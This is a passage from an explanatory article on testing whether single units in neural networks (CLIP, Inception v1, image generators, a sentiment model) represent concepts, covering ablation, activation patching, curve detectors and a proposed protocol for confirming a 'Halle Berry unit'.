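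The two studies are compatible, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a unit selective for one person. If Berry appears in one picture in 100,000, a network that could no longer recognize her would lose at most 0.001 percentage points of overall accuracy, or half a picture in a test set of 50,000. A unit that contributes a little to everything would look 100 times more important if removing it made the network misclassify one more picture in a thousand.

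This explains the ImageNet result better than the CIFAR-10 result. With 1,000 classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, but with ten classes it lowers accuracy by 10 points, which would be hard to miss. The selective units in the CIFAR-10 network were probably dispensable for another reason, such as other units serving the same function.

### A few units for ski resorts

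Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured the damage class by class in a larger place classifier, VGG-16. They tested how well it could tell one class from all others, weighting the two sides equally so that guessing gives 50 percent. It scored 81.4 percent for ski resorts.

The four units whose individual removal lowered this score most respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four of the layer's 512 units lowered the score to 64.0 percent, and removing the 20 most important lowered it to 53.5 percent, close to guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. When the researchers kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, the ski resort score was still 77.7 percent. The same pattern held on average across the classes. The researchers ranked the units on training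 pictures and measured the effect of removing them on other pictures, so the ranking wasn't fitted to the test pictures.

The experiment gives strong evidence that the network depends on a small group of units to recognize ski resorts. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the snow unit as a sign of snow, because recognizing a ski resort also depends on many other things. A sharper test would check that removing the unit makes the network worse at recognizing snowy classes but not snowless ones. Bau and colleagues did find that the units that best match a visual concept tend to be important for many classes, as we would expect if the network used a snow unit to recognize every place with snow.

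### Networks trained without selective units

Ablation shows what a finished network relies on. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training lowers selectivity when α is negative and raises it when α is positive. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an α of −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. At −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. In a CIFAR-10 network, the researchers cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. Raising selectivity hurt accuracy far more. Even the smallest positive α they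 tried lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and an α of 5 reduced it to about 25 percent.

Perhaps selectivity only moved from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combination in each layer. These combinations also became less selective as the pressure grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about the same. They suggest that closeness to the output layer weakens the effect there. Those layers are the most relevant to concept neurons, and in them class selectivity may have moved from units to combinations.

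The results are good evidence that image classifiers don't need class-selective units. They provide little evidence about whether a particular network uses a particular unit, since a network that could have learned to work without its bed unit may still depend on it. Class selectivity also differs from concept selectivity. A perfect bed detector fires for bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so it is only modestly selective for any one class of place, and training against class selectivity might leave it largely intact.

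*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which networks trained to be less selective also performed better on naturally corrupted pictures. This result, too, is about what helps a network as a whole.

### The sentiment unit

Some of the clearest cases of a unit changing what a network does come from networks that produce text or images. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

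A threshold on this unit's final activation classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88 percent. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the network keeps almost all of its information about sentiment in one number. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the other 4,095 units might have done nearly as well without the sentiment unit. Testing them alone would show whether the information is concentrated in the sentiment unit or also present in the others.

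To test sufficiency, they had the network write reviews while holding the unit at 1 or −1, the ends of its range. At 1 it wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

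So the unit can steer the tone of a review. But Radford and colleagues showed only a handful of samples, reported no scores for them, and did not try the same thing with other units. They did not remove the sentiment unit either, but Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study in which Donnelly and Roegiest did, with "equivocal effects on performance". The sentiment unit may therefore be sufficient to change the output without being necessary for it.

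Sentiment is also a much easier concept to test than a person. Every review has some tone, so a sentiment unit is always relevant and a small effect shows up quickly, while a unit for Halle Berry would do nothing in almost every review.

### Trees, doors and windows in image generators

An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, layer by layer. Its units are computed before the picture exists, so a unit whose activation matches the places where trees appear may be helping to draw the trees, but it isn't detecting them.

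In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the units in one layer of a church-scene generator by how closely they matched trees. Removing the top 20 reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3 percent over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed as they were, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The unrelated-concept control is convincing here because the rest of each picture remained realistic.

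Forcing units on also worked, but the effect depended on location. Activating 20 door units on a building produced a door whose size and style suited the building, while activating them on a tree or in the sky almost never produced one. Later layers therefore combine the units' activations with the surrounding context, and testing only in the sky would have missed the units' role.

These results are about groups of units. Bau and colleagues searched for sets because, as they report in their 2018 paper, objects tend to depend on more than one unit. In one layer of a generator of living rooms, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas or parts of them. A single unit can even match an object well without being needed to draw it. In a generator of kitchens, a threshold on unit 314 predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window, but the generator often drew windows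 while this unit was inactive.

Removing 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms, but it only made the tables and chairs smaller or fewer. The researchers suspect that the network has not learned to generate a conference room without chairs. A failed ablation may therefore reflect how tightly a concept is tied to the rest of the scene.

### Piggy banks and dollar signs in CLIP

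Goh and colleagues examined how CLIP's units could support ordinary image classification. They used a sparse linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a trained network's activations as input and has most of its own weights forced to zero. With an average of three units per class, the probe had the right ImageNet category among its five best guesses for 56.4 percent of pictures, compared with 0.5 percent for random guessing.

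This shows that a few units hold a lot of readable information, the first of the three facts. The researchers trained the probe's weights themselves, so the probe can't show how CLIP uses those units when it matches a picture with a caption.

The evidence closest to a causal test comes from unit 1330, a finance unit that fires for piggy banks and for the text "$$$". When the researchers put dollar signs on a photograph of a poodle, the unit fired and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. They call this a typographic attack. The word "pizza" on the chihuahua was another, and The Decoder reported that a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple fooled CLIP in the same way. Fortune (2021) described the weakness as a way to deliberately make the system misidentify objects.

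However, the dollar signs change the picture, so they may affect hundreds of units besides the finance unit, including some that respond to writing in general or to money. Any of these could have produced the wrong answer. The experiment shows that the picture affects both the finance unit and the answer, which would be true even if the unit had no effect on the answer.

Two further runs would separate these possibilities. In the first, the researcher keeps the dollar signs on the poodle but holds unit 1330 at the value it had for the plain photograph. If CLIP labels the picture a dog again, the attack depended on the unit. In the second, the researcher uses the plain photograph and sets the unit to the value that the dollar signs produced. If CLIP now labels the picture a piggy bank, changing the unit was enough to cause the error. This method, called activation patching, uses only values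 that the unit takes for real pictures.

### When other units hide a role

Suppose a network names Berry whenever the activations of two units sum to more than 5, and each unit has an activation of 10 for her. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 10, so the network still names her. Removing both leaves 0, so it doesn't. Someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network's answer depends only on these two units.

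Trained networks often hold copies of the same information in several places. Morcos and colleagues point out that copying information into several directions can protect a network trained with dropout. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that different units represent some of the same features, and that performance could be restored to within four percentage points of its original level even after about 80 percent of the filters in the most important layers were removed.

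Dropout had a related effect in the place classifier of Zhou and colleagues. When they applied it to the last convolutional layer, removing any single unit did much less harm to the class it affected most. This may partly be because other units duplicated the removed one. But the layer also had far fewer units that matched a visual concept, so the network had spread the information across units. In the small networks of Gale and colleagues, however, heavy dropout produced more localist units, so its effect seems to depend on the network.

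The remedy is to remove units in groups. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed the unit whose removal lowered accuracy most, then the next, and so on. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Amjad and colleagues, cited in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, agreed with Morcos's group on single ablations, but when they removed many units together they found signs that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

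A group test, though, doesn't show whether any single unit is necessary. Removing enough units will destroy recognition of Halle Berry along with everything else, so the size of the group matters. If the network needs 30 units to recognize her, none of which is necessary alone, it has a sparse code for her. Each of the 30 could still count as a Berry unit, as each of Lettvin's 18,000 cells was a mother cell, but only if it passed the selectivity tests by itself.

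### When an extreme setting invents a role

Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a unit at a value it would hardly ever take would probably cause a drastic loss of performance. That loss would not reflect what the unit normally does. In the five-feature example, unit 1 ranges between −0.81 and 1 when one thing is present at a time. Setting it to −3 for a picture of Berry makes the network output 2.12 for both pizza and tubas, about three times as much as for a picture that shows pizza.

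The most direct recent test of units for individual people has this problem. Yona and colleagues multiplied the Obama unit's activation by −3. If the unit's normal activation is a, setting it to zero changes what later layers receive by −a times the unit's weights. Multiplying it by −3 changes what they receive by −4a times the weights, which is four times as much.

Removing a unit and reversing its sign can give different results. Suppose ten units each add 1 to a score for Obama, and the model gets facts about him right if the total exceeds 7. If one unit is removed, the total is 9 and the model is still right. If its contribution is instead multiplied by −3, the total is 6 and the model fails. The reversal would make the unit look necessary, although the model works without it.

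The check that the model kept its facts about Trump is also less demanding than it looks. Multiplying a number close to zero by −3 leaves it close to zero, so a unit that is barely active for Trump will pass whatever its weights are. A stricter control would set the unit to the same negative value in questions about Trump as in questions about Obama, and check whether the model's score on Trump fell. It would also help to reverse another unit that is just as active in questions about Obama.

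The result is still more than a correlation, because the later layers use the unit's output and reversing it impairs the model's output about the person the unit is supposed to represent. The test doesn't show how much the model normally depends on the unit, so the reversal should be paired with an ordinary ablation.

Other recent studies, such as Arora and colleagues' on verbs and Gao and colleagues' on quotation marks, find a causal role mostly in groups of units. Neither study tested a unit for a person, and an ordinary network may use as many units to represent a person as it does to represent a rule of grammar.

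## What it would take to confirm a Halle Berry unit

No one appears to have tested the same unit for selectivity to a person, identity and causal role. The most thoroughly examined hidden units respond to curved lines, which are much simpler than a person, and are found in the image classifier Inception v1. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls them probably the best characterized units in that network. The work that confirmed them is the closest thing to a template for confirming a Halle Berry unit.

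### How researchers confirmed the curve detectors

Layer 3b, an early layer of Inception v1, has ten curve detectors. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels that face a particular direction, and fires less as the curve rotates away from that direction. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI chose these units because researchers disagreed about whether hidden units have meanings. Most accepted that the first layer detects edges, but many doubted that later layers have units for ears or faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges. They are also easy to draw in any number, and the units are close enough to the pixels that the researchers could trace their connections back to the input.

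It is fairly easy to show that an image contains a curve whenever one of these units fires strongly. The researchers separated four claims that are harder to establish:

- Causality: the curve makes the unit fire, and not something else that tends to appear with curves.
- Generality: the unit responds to a wide variety of curves, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the unit has no second, unrelated function.
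- Family: the ten units together cover every direction a curve can face.

"Causality" here covers only what drives the unit. Whether the unit affects the network's answer is a separate matter.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for these claims. Four concern the unit's responses: feature visualization, dataset examples, drawn curves and rotated images. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers optimized for varied images, which is evidence against the unit having a second, equally strong meaning. Drawn curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, while straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect. When the researchers rotated an image that made one unit fire, that unit gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next direction started.

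The dataset examples took the most manual work, and the researchers did it for only one unit, 3b:379, which fires in only 11 percent of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images from across its activation range without seeing the activations, a procedure he and his colleagues later applied to the Trump unit. He used four groups: curves facing the unit's preferred direction, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves facing more than 45 degrees away. The groups matched the activations well. Images with the strongest activations showed clear curves, those with weaker activations showed curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and those with the most negative activations showed curves facing the wrong way.

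The researchers gave no precision-recall curve because they did not trust the recall. Weak activations are so much more common than strong ones that most of the images labelled as curves would be among the many that activate the unit weakly or not at all. Recall would then depend mainly on labelling errors in that group. Such errors were likely, since Cammarata began to see afterimages after sorting hundreds of curves and could not always tell whether a faint curve was there.

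The researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images adds 0.5 to the unit's average activation, as much as an activation of 50 that occurs once in 100 images. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the unit's average activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, but a unit that also responded weakly to something else would give the same result.

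To check, they multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading into 3b:379 and visualized the result, which shows what made the unit fire for a given image. Many images without an obvious curve contained a subtle one. Many of the images that activate the unit most strongly are clocks, so it could have been labeled a clock detector, but the visualizations traced the response to the curves in the clocks. This evidence may be partly circular, though, because the units that feed 3b:379 mostly detect lines and smaller curves, so a visualization built from them will tend to show lines and curves.

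### Reading and rewriting the weights

The other three arguments come from the weights. The first is that the weights into a curve detector contain a recognizable method for detecting curves. The positive weights lie along the shape of a curve, so at each point the unit adds up evidence for a short piece of curve facing the right way. Pieces facing the opposite way have negative weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing, although there were many small weights they didn't understand. The second argument is that later layers use the curve detectors as expected, to build units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

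In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a copy of the circuit by hand as their final argument. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that one of the researchers chose the roughly 50,000 weights without looking at the original network. The handmade units respond much like the originals to drawn curves of many sizes and directions, but they handle colours and textures less well.

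This test is demanding because anything the explanation misses will also be missing from the copy. But the published comparison used drawn curves, so it can't show whether the original units also respond to something unexpected in photographs. Olah and colleagues concede that all seven arguments together still leave room for a second kind of stimulus, as long as it is rare or activates the units weakly.

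The family claim has held up less well. The ten units leave gaps, two of them large, between the directions they cover. The researchers knew this and pointed to "double curve" units, which respond to curves facing two different ways and partly fill the gaps. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found features that detect curves in several of the gaps. One double-curve unit split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a remaining double-curve feature, which weakened when Gorton trained the autoencoder to be sparser. The layer therefore represents more curve directions than can be found by looking at single units. Gorton presents these results as early examples, not a systematic survey.

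### Which arguments carry over to a person

| Argument | For a Halle Berry unit |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Carries over as a source of hypotheses |
| Dataset examples | Carries over, but needs far more images because she is rare |
| Synthetic examples | Carries over in part, with edited photographs in place of drawings |
| Joint tuning (rotated images) | Does not carry over |
| How the weights build the unit | Possible in principle, but the circuit is much deeper |
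| How later layers use the unit | Carries over |
| Handwritten copy | Out of reach with the methods used for curves |

The rotation test depends on the geometry of curves. A full turn takes a curve through every direction, and most of those directions have a detector. No comparable operation turns Halle Berry into every other person, and most people have no unit of their own in CLIP, so the family claim does not apply either. The nearest substitute would be a series of images in which her face gradually changes into another actress's. A unit for Berry should stop responding at about the point where people stop recognizing her.

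The weights are also harder to explain without this symmetry. Shah estimates that the symmetry reduced the amount to understand by a factor of about 50 for curve detectors, because explaining one detector nearly explains the others. Explaining a Halle Berry unit would explain less of a Donald Trump unit, because each person has a different face, name and set of associations.

Olah and colleagues expect arguments from the weights to remain easy for units that detect complex things, although synthetic images become laborious to make. For dog heads, they suggest using a 3D model to produce images from many angles. They traced a circuit for dog heads through four layers, but a unit near the end of CLIP's image encoder has dozens of layers beneath it and would have to combine a face with the letters of a name, so arguments from its weights may be harder. Pruning the network is a partial remedy.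 *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes how to remove weights that contribute little to one chosen feature, leaving a smaller network that still computes it and that a researcher can inspect.

### A protocol for a Halle Berry unit

A sensible order starts with the quickest tests, so that a wrong label is ruled out before anyone spends months tracing weights. The early tests cover what makes the unit fire, and the later ones how the network uses it.

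1. Write down the label and its rivals before scoring the unit. The label might be "images that show Halle Berry or her written name", and the rivals "Catwoman", "the cast of *Catwoman*" and "women who look like Berry". Olah gives a similar list for a supposed dog-head unit, which might instead detect snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The researcher should also fix a rule for choosing the threshold. Two people should then apply the label to the same images separately. If they often disagree, or if no image could separate the label from a rival, there is no testable claim yet.

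2. Test the unit on images that played no part in finding it. Photographs, drawings, pictures in costume and the written name need separate scores, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. By the rule of three, silence for 30 independent drawings means, with 95 percent confidence, that the unit fires for fewer than 10 percent of such drawings. That would refute the claim that the unit responds to Berry in any form, although it might still be a unit for photographs of her.

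3. Add near misses. These should include Berry's co-stars, other actresses as Catwoman, other Oscar winners and women who resemble her. Her name needs near misses too. Unit 244 in CLIP responds to real spiders as well as to Spider-Man, so a unit for Berry might respond to strawberries. If any of these groups makes the unit fire as strongly as Berry does, the label is wrong. Weaker responses don't refute the label, but they raise the possibility that the unit represents a topic.

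4. Sample naturally across the whole range of activation. The images should come at random from a collection like the one the network learned from, and the people labelling them should not see the activations. Gorton divided the range from zero to the maximum into ten equal intervals and drew random images from each. A sample of this kind shows what the unit responds to at each level, but the researcher has to weight each level by how common it is before calculating precision. The label fails if most firings show something else at every threshold. A band of moderate activations that consistently shows another subject would refute a claim of purity, even if the strongest images all show Berry.

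5. Run the same tests on every other unit in the layer, on random directions and on an untrained copy of the network. A fresh set of images should then confirm the winner. If many random directions score as well as the unit, its score is not evidence that the unit is special. If a combination of 30 units scores far better than any one of them, the network represents Berry, but mostly in a direction.

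6. Trace the weights on both sides of the unit. The largest positive inputs should come from units for faces, hair or letters that make sense for Berry. If the unit gets most of its activation from units for red carpets and camera flashes, its response to her is a by-product. The output side is easier in CLIP, because each caption supplies weights for the units near the end of the image encoder. Goh and colleagues searched for the text that best matched particular emotion units, and for a happiness unit they got text containing "smile" and "happiness", although they picked their examples from a set of 28. For a Berry unit, captions that name her should have larger weights than captions that name other actresses. If they don't, the network is not using the unit to identify her.

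7. Switch the unit off, then set it to the value it normally has for Berry. Each change should move the score for her name in the expected direction, and by more than it moves the scores for other people. Goh and colleagues ran a version of the second test on emotion units. They raised a unit's activation for a blank image and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word rose. A specific prediction makes the test stronger. Olah reports that removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks made Inception v1 misclassify animals that face right.

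The choice of captions can distort the result. Shah notes that CLIP may label an apple with a note saying "iPod" as an iPod only because it must pick from a fixed list of categories, and that better-worded captions reduce such mistakes. The list for a Berry unit should therefore include captions such as "an impersonator of Halle Berry". If neither switching the unit off nor setting its value affects her score, the claim that the network uses the unit fails, unless a group test finds other units that can take over its role.

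8. Repeat the search in a network trained from a different random start. Failure here would not refute the finding in the first network. It would refute the broader claim that networks of this kind reliably learn a Halle Berry unit. Goh and colleagues found an Australia unit in every CLIP model they examined but a United Kingdom unit in only some of them, with a Europe unit apparently taking over in the others. Olah and colleagues warn that units in two networks can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur in one and a dog's body in the other, so the near misses have to be part of the repeat.

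### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher runs a million web images through a network and records the activations of a candidate Halle Berry unit. Twenty-two of the images show her. The researcher then counts how often the unit fires at each of two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images that make the unit fire | 500 | 11 |
| Of these, images that show Berry | 20 | 9 |
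| Precision | 4% | 82% |
| Recall | 91% | 41% |
| False positive rate | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |

Both thresholds support a claim of correlation. If the unit had nothing to do with Berry, 500 firings would include about 0.01 images of her on average, but here they include 20.

The unit doesn't fully detect Berry at either threshold. Images below the low threshold almost certainly don't show her, since only 2 of those 999,500 images do, but 24 out of 25 images above it don't show her either. At the high threshold, the unit misses 13 of the 22 images of her. The researcher can claim that a very high activation probably indicates Berry, but should report the 41 percent recall along with that claim.

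Even the 82 percent is uncertain, because it rests on 11 images, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 52 to 95 percent. With ten million images and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 74 and 88 percent.

Exclusivity fails at both thresholds. If the two wrong images above the high threshold are labelling mistakes, it fails only for weaker firings. The researcher should look at what the 480 wrong images show. If 300 of them show strawberries, the unit has a second meaning. If most show other actresses, it looks more like a topic feature. The wrong images' share of the total activation matters too. Suppose images above the high threshold have an average activation of 30, and those between the two thresholds have an average of 5. Berry images then account for 325 of a total activation of 2,775, or about 12 percent, well below the 55 percent for curves in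 unit 3b:379.

Neither count bears on the last claim, that the network uses the unit.

In practice, the hardest number to get is the 22, the total number of images that show Berry. To measure precision, people need to label only the 500 images that make the unit fire. To measure recall, they also have to find Berry among the 999,500 that don't, and a random sample of 1,000 of those has only a 0.2 percent chance of including one of the two missed images. If people instead label all 999,500 and wrongly see Berry in one of every 1,000, the unit seems to miss about 1,000 images of her, and its measured recall falls from 91 percent to 2 percent. Labelling errors of this kind are why the researchers who studied curve detectors gave no precision-recall curve.

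It is more practical to collect images of Berry separately and count how many make the unit fire. Goh and colleagues did this with the Trump unit, but they note that an image search may not return a representative sample, so recall measured this way will probably be too high.

### How the known cases do

The table shows how the best-known cases do on the same tests. "Not run" means the studies of that cell or unit report no such test, and "not possible" means no one can do the test on a single cell in a patient.

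Some of the grades depend on how the unit is labeled. The Spider-Man unit fails the near-miss test as a unit for the character, but it would pass as a unit for Spider-Man and spiders. The neuroscientist Martin Tovee said of the Halle Berry cell that "nobody's saying that it's a grandmother cell" (Nature News, 2005). The curve detectors did well on a wider range of tests than the other units, but their concept was also the easiest to draw, vary and trace.

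| Test | Halle Berry cell | Spider-Man unit | Trump unit | Monarch butterfly unit | Curve detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different forms of the concept | Passed: photographs, drawing, name | Passed: photographs, drawings, words | Passed: photographs, caricatures, slogans | Not run: photographs only | Passed: colours, textures, sizes |
| Near misses | Mostly passed: silent for other Catwomen, but data not shown | Failed: fires for spiders | Partly passed: weaker for Pence and Bannon | Not run separately | Mostly passed: weaker for lines and angles |
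| Precision across the activation range | Not run | Not run | Passed at very high activations only | Failed except among the strongest images | Partly passed: 55% of expected activation |
| Recall on a natural sample | Not run | Not run | Not run | Failed: about 5% among the strongest 60 images | Not run: too sensitive to labelling errors |
| Comparison with other units and random directions | Not run | Not run | Not run | Other units only: another monarch unit did better on one measure | Not run with random directions |
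| Weights traced in and out | Not possible | Not run | Not run | Not run | Passed, including a handwritten copy |
| Unit switched off or set, and the network's answer measured | Not possible | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Found again in other networks or brains | Not run | Not run | Passed: every CLIP model examined | Not run | Passed informally: several image classifiers |
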